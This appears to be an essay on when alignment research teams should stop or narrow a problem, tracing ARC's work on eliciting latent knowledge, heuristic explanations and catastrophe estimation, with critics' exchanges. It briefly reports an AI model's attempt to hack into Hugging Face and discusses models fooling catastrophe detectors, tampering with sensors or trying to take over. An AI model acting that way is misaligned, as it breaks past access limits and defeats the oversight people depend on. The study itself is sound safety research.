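Suppose that by 29 March the team has made eight attempts. Seven failed because a simulator could satisfy the objective with a small extra component. The eighth failed because its objective took too long to compute, which might be fixable. The midpoint condition is not met, so work continues. By 31 May six more attempts have failed, including two that tried to speed up the eighth. One researcher feels close to a solution and asks for another two months.

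Under the rule, research ends that day and the write-up begins. If the researcher has a new idea, the reviewer can ask for a page describing it and check whether any recorded counterexample defeats it. An idea that survives is new information and might justify an amendment allowing one more three-week attempt. The researcher may also feel close to a solution, but they may have felt that way in March too, and the feeling is harder to assess than a written idea.

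The team does not need to spend long arguing about the exact number of attempts, because setting the limit slightly too high or too low makes little difference in the stopping calculation. Sticking to an approximate limit is therefore more useful than repeatedly postponing a precise one.

### ARC's forecast for ELK

ARC has published enough about its plans that we can test this procedure on a real case. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues wrote that they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving ELK or towards "a clear sense of why the problem is hard". They saw little reason yet to think they were stuck.

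This was a hopeful forecast, and the team did not present it as a stopping rule. It had two of the six parts, a detailed formulation and a date, and, unusually, it counted a good explanation of failure as progress. But the team did not define "significant progress" or say what they would do if neither kind of progress came.

By the deadline, ARC had a different approach. On 1 December 2022, *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 2022) explained it using a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. In the example, scientists do not know the rules and can see only two cells, A and B, through sensors. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps, so by coincidence B should fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of time steps. It does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often,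 because gliders travel from A to B.

The scientists train a model that reproduces the sensor readings, then search inside it for an explanation of the pattern. The explanation is a heuristic argument, a chain of reasonable estimates that need not be a proof. Treating all cells as independent gives no connection between A and B. Adding that a glider sometimes forms and meets nothing on its way gives a rate of about 0.004%, much closer to the truth. When the pattern appears again, the scientists can check whether the steps in the argument happened. If they didn't, something else made the sensors fire.

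In the SmartVault, the equivalent would be to find the usual reason the camera shows a diamond, and raise an alarm when it shows one for another reason. But a glider from an unusual source would also raise the alarm. Christiano acknowledged that a detector for anything unusual could be useful but would not solve ELK. He had an idea for recognizing unusual gliders, but wrote that ARC was "just not sure if it will work".

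It is hard to say whether the forecast came true. ARC had a new approach with a worked example, which its supporters could call significant progress, but it had found no core obstruction and so had no clear sense of why ELK was hard. A criterion written in 2021 would have settled the matter. It could have required a method that survived a month of attacks, or one test case that defeated every known method, and the forecast would have failed by either standard.

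The Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept the ELK formulation in 2022, so its change of approach did not weaken the problem. It started work on a subproblem, explaining a model's behaviour, that it hoped would lead to a solution. ARC's 2025 job posting, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, still described ELK as the high-level agenda and heuristic reasoning as an approach to it. Settling for an anomaly detector would have been a weakening, as Christiano had said in advance. He did not link the change of approach to the forecast's deadline or to any other criterion.

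On its research page, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it expects to stay with similar theoretical problems until it either becomes "more pessimistic about tractability" or grows enough to branch out. This is sensible, but it cannot work as a stopping rule because nobody has said how pessimistic ARC would have to become, or what evidence would make it so. ARC's 2025 job posting mentions a weekly meeting where the team, then four permanent members, often discussed its research priorities. Frequent reviews help a team notice new information, but without a written criterion, the team can postpone the decision at each review.

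### The turn to competing with sampling

Over the next few years, the research programme narrowed. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, reports that by the time he left in January 2025, ARC had put aside, but not permanently abandoned, its attempt to build a general formal language for heuristic arguments. It was concentrating on small networks that perform exact tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. A complete explanation is at least possible in principle for such tasks, because the answers don't depend on facts about the outside world.

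Later in 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described "a re-orientation around a more specific goal", which was to predict a network's outputs better than random sampling can. According to *Competing with sampling*, this goal was more concrete than the earlier ones and more directly tied to useful applications. The post also reports faster progress than in any year since its author first joined ARC as an intern in 2022.

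To an outsider, this looked like a new problem. After two weeks at ARC in December 2025, a visiting physicist wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that its agenda had shifted since ELK. The physicist had found ELK hard to turn into experiments, but found the new problems "astonishingly concrete" and often a matter of doing combinatorics at a whiteboard.

The change is better described as a move to another subproblem. ARC's new scheme shares a difficulty with ELK, which is that a model might fool the catastrophe detector. ARC set that difficulty aside and concentrated on estimating how likely rare catastrophes are. It believes its agenda can address both problems. If ARC ever treated solving the estimation problem as sufficient, it would have weakened its original goal, because it would be assuming a detector that no model can fool.

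ARC gave good reasons for the change, concreteness and usefulness, but did not cite an earlier milestone it had missed or a budget that had run out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ARC had concluded that the earlier approach was unpromising or had found a better place to begin.

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had given the part of its plan closest to ELK even lower priority. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists this part, detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, as an optional ingredient that is mostly "on the back burner". The glider example was meant to illustrate this method. The post's author could not explain how it would work and suspected that nobody else at ARC could either, although many colleagues remained optimistic. The author thought the most neglected ingredient was a definition of the behaviour to align a model to.

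### Christiano's return

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and announced that he would focus mainly on its research agenda for six months. In *Returning to ARC* he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do the same for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

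A year earlier, Matolcsi had reported that members of the team usually gave the ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance. He left because his own estimate was close to zero. The figures he reported and the later ones come from different people and may refer to different goals and deadlines, so they do not show that ARC has become less confident.

Christiano also expects to find out sooner than before. If ARC fails, he thinks there is "a significant probability" that it will realize this within 6 to 12 months. That is weaker than predicting that failure will probably show by then, and the difference affects what a quiet year would mean. Suppose the chance of success is 10% and a share *s* of failures would become apparent within a year. If no sign of failure has appeared by then, the chance of success becomes

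0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *s*)).

This is about 14% if *s* is 30%, 18% if it is 50%, and 36% if it is 80%. Unless "significant" means most failures, a year without bad news should reassure ARC only slightly. The announcement mentions an AI model's attempt to hack into Hugging Face, which happened in July 2026, so the 12 months cannot end before July 2027.

ARC also changed the agenda's content, and no longer allows an explanation to leave any fact about a pure computation unexplained (see the section on access). In a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano called the new answers less ambiguous and more falsifiable, and thought this would help ARC succeed or fail faster. The change strengthened the subproblem's formulation, because methods that left some logical facts unexplained would no longer qualify. Again, he gave reasons for the change but did not mention a criterion that had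 required it.

The table compares what ARC published at the two dates with the six parts of a stopping rule.

| Part | Forecast of December 2021 | Christiano's statements in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Set out in detail | Three ambitious goals, with "explain" still partly informal |
| Budget | Not stated | Six months of Christiano's main attention |
| Review date | End of 2022 | A window of 6 to 12 months for recognizing failure |
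| Result that ends the work | Not stated | ARC is prepared to give up on a method that scales worse than training |
| Fallback | Not stated | He may return to more work advising governments and AI developers |
| Discovery that reopens it | Not stated | Not stated |

The 2026 statements are closer to a stopping rule. The clearest criterion is the scaling condition, which Christiano gave in a comment on his announcement, although it ends work on a method rather than the whole agenda. He also named the next milestone, explaining the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of small models that ARC trained on algorithmic tasks. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest of them to its own satisfaction.

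Matolcsi, one of the agenda's strongest critics, had independently chosen a similar test. He wrote in 2025 that he would be extremely impressed and surprised by a method that could explain several networks performing different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic cases. ARC could build on this agreement by setting a date for the milestone, asking someone outside the team to judge whether it had been met, and deciding now what it would do if it missed the date. As of early October 2026, its published plans include none of these steps.

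### Signs of stopping too late

No single sign proves that a team has stayed too long, but several together are a reason to hold the review early.

- **The review date moves after the results come in.** An extension is reasonable if it comes with a new idea or tool. It is suspicious if the only reason is that the team needs more time.
- **The arguments for continuing are about the past.** "We have put three years into this" describes a sunk cost. "We can now test an idea in a week that used to take two months" describes a cheaper attempt.
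- **The estimate never falls.** A team that is as confident after 20 failures as it was at the start should be able to say what it learned that offset them.
- **New counterexamples repeat old ones.** The team is then learning little from its failures.
- **The hardest questions always wait for the same future result.** Matolcsi noticed that ARC often put off difficult questions until it could deal with brute regularities in the data. He came to suspect that this was the central question and that the team was avoiding it.

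Christiano's reply to Matolcsi shows how a team can postpone a hard question openly and set a condition for returning to it. He wants to leave real-world data aside until ARC either succeeds or fails at explaining networks in purely computational settings, because he expects the computational part to be harder and thinks ARC could test the rest fairly quickly afterwards. Adding a date would make the postponement safer, since the computational problem could remain open for years.

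### Signs of weakening without saying so

A team can also switch from its original formulation to a weaker one without noticing. This misleads people who rely on the team's results, and it lets the team avoid asking whether the weaker formulation is worth solving.

The most common sign is that the problem's name stays the same while the requirement changes. ARC avoided this in the glider example by stating that an anomaly detector would not count as a solution to ELK. If it had built such a detector and announced progress on ELK without that statement, readers could have thought it had found a way to elicit a model's latent knowledge.

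Another risk is that people forget a temporary assumption. A team might assume a reliable catastrophe detector so that it can study a different difficulty, and state the assumption in its first paper. Later papers might then cite the result without mentioning the assumption. Christiano stated the corresponding limit openly in a comment on *Returning to ARC*. He explained that a good estimator could be used to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That probability should rise sharply if a model began trying to take over, unless people would notice nothing even when they investigated. He thought that answering such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but that the remaining cases would need further work.

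Test cases can change in the same way. When the organizers of ARC's estimation contest switched to wider and shallower networks, they announced the change and the reason, so anyone can take it into account when the second phase ends. If they had dropped the deeper networks without saying so, a success would have looked more general than it was.

To notice when the problem has changed, a team can compare its current work with the formulation it recorded and dated, checking the situations, the requirement, the access and the cost at every review. It should also go through the old list of counterexamples and mark each one as answered, excluded by a stated assumption or still open. If a counterexample is no longer discussed and fits none of these categories, the team has probably weakened the problem without deciding to.

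## Why researchers stop at different points

Two teams can each write a careful stopping rule for the same formulation and still choose very different limits. Researchers often put this down to taste, as if there were nothing more to say about it. But much of research taste consists of judgements that people can state and compare:

- how likely it is that any method satisfies the formulation
- how plausible a failure story must be before it rules out a method
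- how much of the full benefit a partial solution would bring
- whether arguments on paper or experiments on current models deserve more trust.

Researchers' prior probability that a solution exists strongly affects when they stop. With the other values in the stopping calculation unchanged, a researcher who starts at 25% stops after 6 failures, and one who starts at 50% stops after 28. The original team started at 40% and stopped after 20. The 25% and 50% figures are the two ends of Christiano's 2021 estimate, though he was estimating the chance of finding a method, not the chance that one exists.

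The table gives the expected net gain from each limit, depending on which prior is right.

| Work stops after | Right prior is 25% | Right prior is 40% | Right prior is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 failures | 0.8 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| 20 failures | −2.2 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| 28 failures | −5.8 | 7.6 | 16.5 |

A researcher who starts with a prior of 50% when 25% is right loses 6.6, and one who starts with 25% when 50% is right loses 8.9. A researcher therefore loses far more from a badly wrong prior than from stopping a few attempts early or late.

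A team may stop early because it is pessimistic about the problem or because it values a partial solution highly, and an outsider can't tell which from the stopping point alone. If the original team valued its partial solution 40 points more highly, V − W would fall from 100 to 60 and it too would stop after 6 failures.

### Christiano's reasons for optimism

In *My research methodology*, Christiano gives several reasons for his estimate. The project had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and he had since found plausible approaches to difficulties that once made him feel almost hopeless. He also argues that modern machine learning relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales, so alignment might too.

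He also had a strong feeling that egregious misalignment ought to be avoidable. In the comments, he compared such misalignment to unzipping a malicious file that makes a computer send its owner's keystrokes to a stranger. This can easily happen if programmers take no precautions, but he thought good code should be able to prevent it, however file compression turns out to work.

One commenter objected that optimizing for almost anything produces misalignment by default, and that nobody could yet write down a training scheme that avoids it. Another pointed out that most conceivable bridges would fall down, but the ones engineers build usually don't. The reply was that nobody can sketch a working design for AI the way engineers can for a bridge. Christiano's feeling may usefully guide his own work, but it can't do much to persuade someone who doesn't share it.

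His claim that theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear obstacle is easier to test. Some problems close to alignment theory fit it. Cryptographers proved that virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible and proposed a weaker goal, and 19 years after that proposal they had a construction based on well-studied assumptions. A counterexample disproved the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling. Researchers found a clear obstacle to debate, obfuscated arguments, within three years. But ELK has been open since 2021, with neither a solution nor an obstacle that covers every method, and P versus NP has been open since 1971.

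The sample is small, but the problems with precise statements have fared better than ELK. Christiano doubts that full precision is what makes theoretical problems soluble. He points out that modern cryptography began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and that exact definitions came later. He also notes that academics tend to pick problems they expect to be tractable, so their success rate probably overstates the odds of solving a problem chosen because it matters.

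Even if the claim is true, we can infer little from it about how long an answer will take. A proof that takes twenty years won't help a team that has to switch to its fallback within two years.

One reader asked why the history of cryptography, where systems with security proofs have still been broken, did not make Christiano more pessimistic. He replied that theorists can usually describe such attacks in advance, and that the problem is mostly that people don't prioritize security. He said he might become more pessimistic if he walked through cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

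### When a failure story is convincing enough

Shah asked Christiano how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to return to looking for a new algorithm. Christiano answered with his usual low bar, which is that a story counts until someone proves it implausible.

Christiano's own history with iterated amplification shows that a low bar doesn't always lead to a quick decision. Until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental extra ingredients. He explained the delay partly by a move into applied work in 2016, which slowed changes in his theoretical views, and partly by not yet having worked out what safety required in the worst case. He discussed the difficulties at OpenAI, mostly with Irving, who he thinks was never as worried about them. He partly attributed this to a difference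 in method, since he focused on the worst case and Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his work on AI forecasting, asked whether the possible standards form a scale. In his version, people are satisfied with an alignment method when:

1. they can tell a story about how it works (naive alignment)
2. they have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome (typical-case alignment)
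3. they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure (worst-case alignment)
4. they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible (ordinary paranoia)
5. they can also write out an argument that the method won't fail, from concrete premises that each seem highly likely to be true (security mindset).

Kokotajlo placed Christiano at worst-case alignment, but noted that the position depends on what "plausible" means. A loose meaning pushes the method towards ordinary paranoia, and a strict one towards typical-case alignment. Christiano saw no sharp line between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia. He was happy for the most plausible remaining failure to become steadily less plausible until it was obviously absurd. He regarded a written argument as a further stopping point, and expected experiments to replace more of the theoretical work as researchers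 went further.

A researcher's position on this scale affects how they treat a doubtful counterexample. In the ELK contest, ARC rejected proposals to compress the predictor's internal state, although it did not know whether the dishonest compressor in its counterexample was feasible. A researcher with a typical-case standard might have stopped at that point and started building the method.

The standard may have little effect on when researchers give up. Suppose a looser standard raises the prior from 40 to 50% and the chance of success per attempt from 5 to 10%. Researchers then stop after 21 failures instead of 20, but their chance of having succeeded by then rises from 26 to 45%. The extra successes are methods that a stricter researcher would have rejected, so they may be worth less.

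### Whether worst-case work leads into a corner

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, worried that the builder-breaker method makes people assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". On this view, people working on a worst-case formulation drop ordinary methods too early, and so continue far too long with strange ones.

His example was an AI system that first learns by imitation and prediction, then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. A breaker would say that the system might understand the feedback process and pursue good feedback instead of diamonds. Turner thought this depended on details of training. If the first rewards strengthened the system's existing concept of diamonds, the system might never develop a desire for good feedback. Researchers could study this with current models, but in his experience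 people heard the counterexample and concluded that basic reinforcement learning wouldn't work.

Abram Demski, who had recommended the builder-breaker method, replied that the builder may answer a counterexample with this kind of argument. He compared the method to a search in which researchers can return to an abandoned branch if the others turn out worse. The builder can also aim for a probabilistic conclusion. If an argument needs at least one of ten coins to land heads, the breaker can object that all ten might land tails. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,000, which may be too high for a plan that must not fail. With a billion coins, the builder could safely ignore the objection.

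Demski agreed that testing an assumption is a legitimate move for the builder. But he admitted to a bias against such tests, because he didn't see how to generalize with confidence from current systems to far more capable ones. Turner said he was criticizing the method as he remembered people using it, not an ideal version of it.

By the end of the exchange, they disagreed mainly about whether training favours systems that don't model their own training process. Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out systems that do would basically solve one of his main concerns, but he thought nobody had found one. The exchange suggests that the method doesn't force researchers to get stuck. A team can still get stuck if it never returns to the approaches it dropped, so a review should include at least one of them and ask whether an experiment could now test the counterexample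 that led the team to drop it.

Some critics have less patience with theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical of Christiano's work on heuristic arguments because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks. Christiano himself thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He concluded that people should do both kinds of work at once, so he doesn't seem to be ignoring the record of deep learning.

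### Whether researchers retreat too soon

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes the opposite complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

In one of his examples, Alice spends a few months on ELK and Bob spends a few months on debate. Alice learns why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob has some toy results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. The field can fill up with people working on easier problems this way even if nobody makes a foolish decision.

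A third newcomer, Carol, sees that tampering with sensors could destroy the feedback that ordinary methods depend on. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without that feedback, has no idea where to start, and returns to something easier. Wentworth thinks she justifies the switch afterwards, perhaps by adding a simplifying assumption and claiming that the problem is impossible without it, or by saying that the easier version is still useful progress.

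A team would give the same reasons for a sound weakening, so the reasons alone can't show whether somebody gave up too early. The team's records can help. Carol has no failed attempts to point to, whereas the stability assumption in debate came five years after Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, and it blocks an identified step in that failure.

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see where to start. In the stopping calculation, this is a claim about their h, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the problem is solvable. The problem isn't worth starting if h is 2%, but it is worth 20 attempts if h is 5%. Alice could therefore be right to leave while someone else is right to stay, so her departure would be weak evidence about ELK itself.

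Wentworth openly assumes in the post that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and leaves the case for that to other essays. In a later review, one reader described most of the post as a complaint that other researchers' taste differs from his, and thought much of what he criticizes is sensible attention to tractability. Another reader found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people with good taste can also do great work by following their curiosity.

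Nate Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), argued that even ELK mostly assumes away the central problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. The new abilities might not come from the training process at all, much as human technology accumulated through culture rather than genes. The system's concepts might also change too fast for the reporter to follow. He compared this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution, learning to decode vision and hunger, and then being unable to decode abstract mathematics when humans invent it.

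Soares thinks ELK requires too little of a solution, while Turner worries that worst-case reasoning requires too much. Both could be right about different parts of the formulation. The formulation covers a huge range of ways training might shape a model, but someone who expects the decisive changes to happen outside training will think it leaves out the most important changes.

### The answers from theorists and experimenters

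Christiano replied that researchers should find the hardest problem they can describe concretely, work on it, and not become too pessimistic about an approach until they can see where it gets stuck. ARC already considered systems that extend their abilities far beyond training, for example by chaining together more logical deductions or learning by trial and error in a new environment. He had also considered systems that search for better strategies internally or invent new ways of thinking. He saw real problems in these cases, but none that looked fatal to the approach. He asked Soares to describe what the AI would be computing when ELK failed.

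Wentworth objected that turning a vague difficulty into a concrete one may be the hardest part. If so, researchers who worked only on concrete problems would skip it. Christiano answered that "concrete" does not have to mean "formalized". He would accept a general difficulty that someone had noticed in a series of particular failures, but he didn't think the sharp left turn came from such a series, because existing strategies failed for simpler reasons.

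Christiano accepts very unlikely stories as counterexamples, but he wants enough detail to see how the failure happens. Soares and Wentworth give more weight to a strong sense that something is missing. A team with that sense can set aside time to turn it into a failure story, and set a date for deciding what to do if nobody succeeds.

Researchers who favour experiments answered Wentworth differently. One commenter argued that the theoretical objections to ELK and debate do not rule out a patchwork of methods that works well enough on real systems. Similarly, the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is thought to have no fast general solution, but restricted versions can be easy. The commenter cited experiments on making language models more robust to harmful behaviour and others in which debate led to more truthful answers. Researchers might never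 have run these experiments if they had treated the worst-case objections as final.

These experiments make progress on an average-case goal but don't answer the worst-case counterexamples. Whether that matters depends on what the patchwork is for. The commenter wanted early AI systems safe enough to help with further alignment research, which is a much weaker requirement than a method that works for any future system.

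### An intermediate goal at ARC

People who disagree about an ambitious plan can sometimes agree on a smaller goal. After reading Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher said the strongest argument for the work did not depend on the full plan that Matolcsi criticized. A formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as fully understanding how a network works would be.

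Matolcsi doubted that the smaller goal avoided his objection about regularities in real-world data. He asked for an example of a framework that didn't have to deal with them and still had many uses. After talking to others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was basically right, because any realistic model with potential alignment problems will have learned from real data. The only exception they had found was estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which they didn't consider especially compelling. The researcher still thought it was easier to work on explanations first, but now saw more reason to study both problems in parallel.

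A team that continues to reach an intermediate goal should check whether the main objection to the full plan also applies to that goal. In this case it did, so the partial solution was a less reliable fallback than it had seemed.

Matolcsi agreed with his former colleagues about much else, and their decisions differed mainly because they disagreed about the project's chance of success. He wrote that the 10 to 20% chance they usually gave would make the project clearly worth working on, and he thought they would do something else if they shared his pessimism. He also hoped that ARC might discover a useful technique along the way.

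### Whether a field gains from disagreement

A field can benefit when its members stop at different points. Suppose three researchers start with priors of 25, 40 and 50% that a solution exists, work on the same formulation and publish their failures. The first leaves after 6 failures in total, the second after 20 and the third after 28. Effort falls as the evidence against a solution grows, while someone is still working on the problem and can notice if a new technique makes it easier.

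The table of priors gives a rough idea of the losses. If 40% is right, the optimist loses about 0.9 by continuing from 20 failures to 28, while a field in which everyone left after 6 would lose 3.7. If 25% is right, the optimist's extra work loses much more. Disagreement helps protect the field against everyone stopping too early, but it is worthwhile only if the loss from the extra work is reasonably small.

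The benefit also depends on researchers sharing their failures. If ten people each privately make the same 20 attempts, the field learns about as much from those 200 attempts as it would from 20. It gains more if the people who stay try different methods, or if those who leave work on a fallback that doesn't depend on the same assumption.

Researchers can give a project the same odds of success and still disagree about its value. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. ARC's work is a backup for that case. A commenter doubted that any method in current use had a real chance of scaling that far. Someone who shares that doubt would see more need for a backup, even if they thought ARC no more likely to succeed than Christiano does.

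Researchers who think a problem is less promising tend to leave it, as Matolcsi did, so those still working on it will usually seem more optimistic than the full group who seriously tried. Outsiders would get a fairer picture of whether the problem is promising by also asking the people who left what changed their minds.

### Telling taste from stubbornness

A good track record is the most obvious sign of good taste, but theorists rarely have a long one. Suppose a researcher gives each of ten large projects a 50% chance of success. Even if those estimates are right, there is about a 5% chance that two or fewer succeed. Ten such projects could take a whole career, so predictions that can be checked sooner are more useful. Before each attempt, a researcher could write down how likely the attempt is to survive a month of criticism, and which known counterexample is most likely to defeat it.

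Christiano's change of mind about amplification counts in his favour because he gave up on an approach he had invested in, but it does not show that his estimate for the worst-case problem was right.

Predictions help only if people can later agree on whether they came true. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* predicted significant progress within six months on two of the three steps in its plan, and named finding explanations as the main technical risk. Matolcsi later wrote that ARC's attempts to create a formal language for explanations had not got very far. The first forecast was therefore probably too optimistic, although nobody had defined "significant". The warning has held up better, since Christiano still puts the chance that finding explanations is tractable at less than 50%.

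Outside review can uncover disagreements that a team has stopped noticing. ARC supported Matolcsi in writing his criticisms and now recommends them to readers of its website. But he reported that, while working there, he never managed to describe the agenda in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu. If an insider couldn't reconstruct the reasons for Christiano and Xu's optimism, a visiting reviewer will probably struggle too. The team should write those reasons down before the review, and the reviewer should try to restate them before criticizing them.

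The reviewer can then ask the team for its prior, its standard for counterexamples, the value it places on the fallback, and the evidence that would change each. Researchers with unusual taste may give surprising answers, but they should be able to stick to them. It is a bad sign if they first defend the project by its chance of success, then, when that falls, by the lessons it teaches, and later by an intermediate goal nobody had mentioned.
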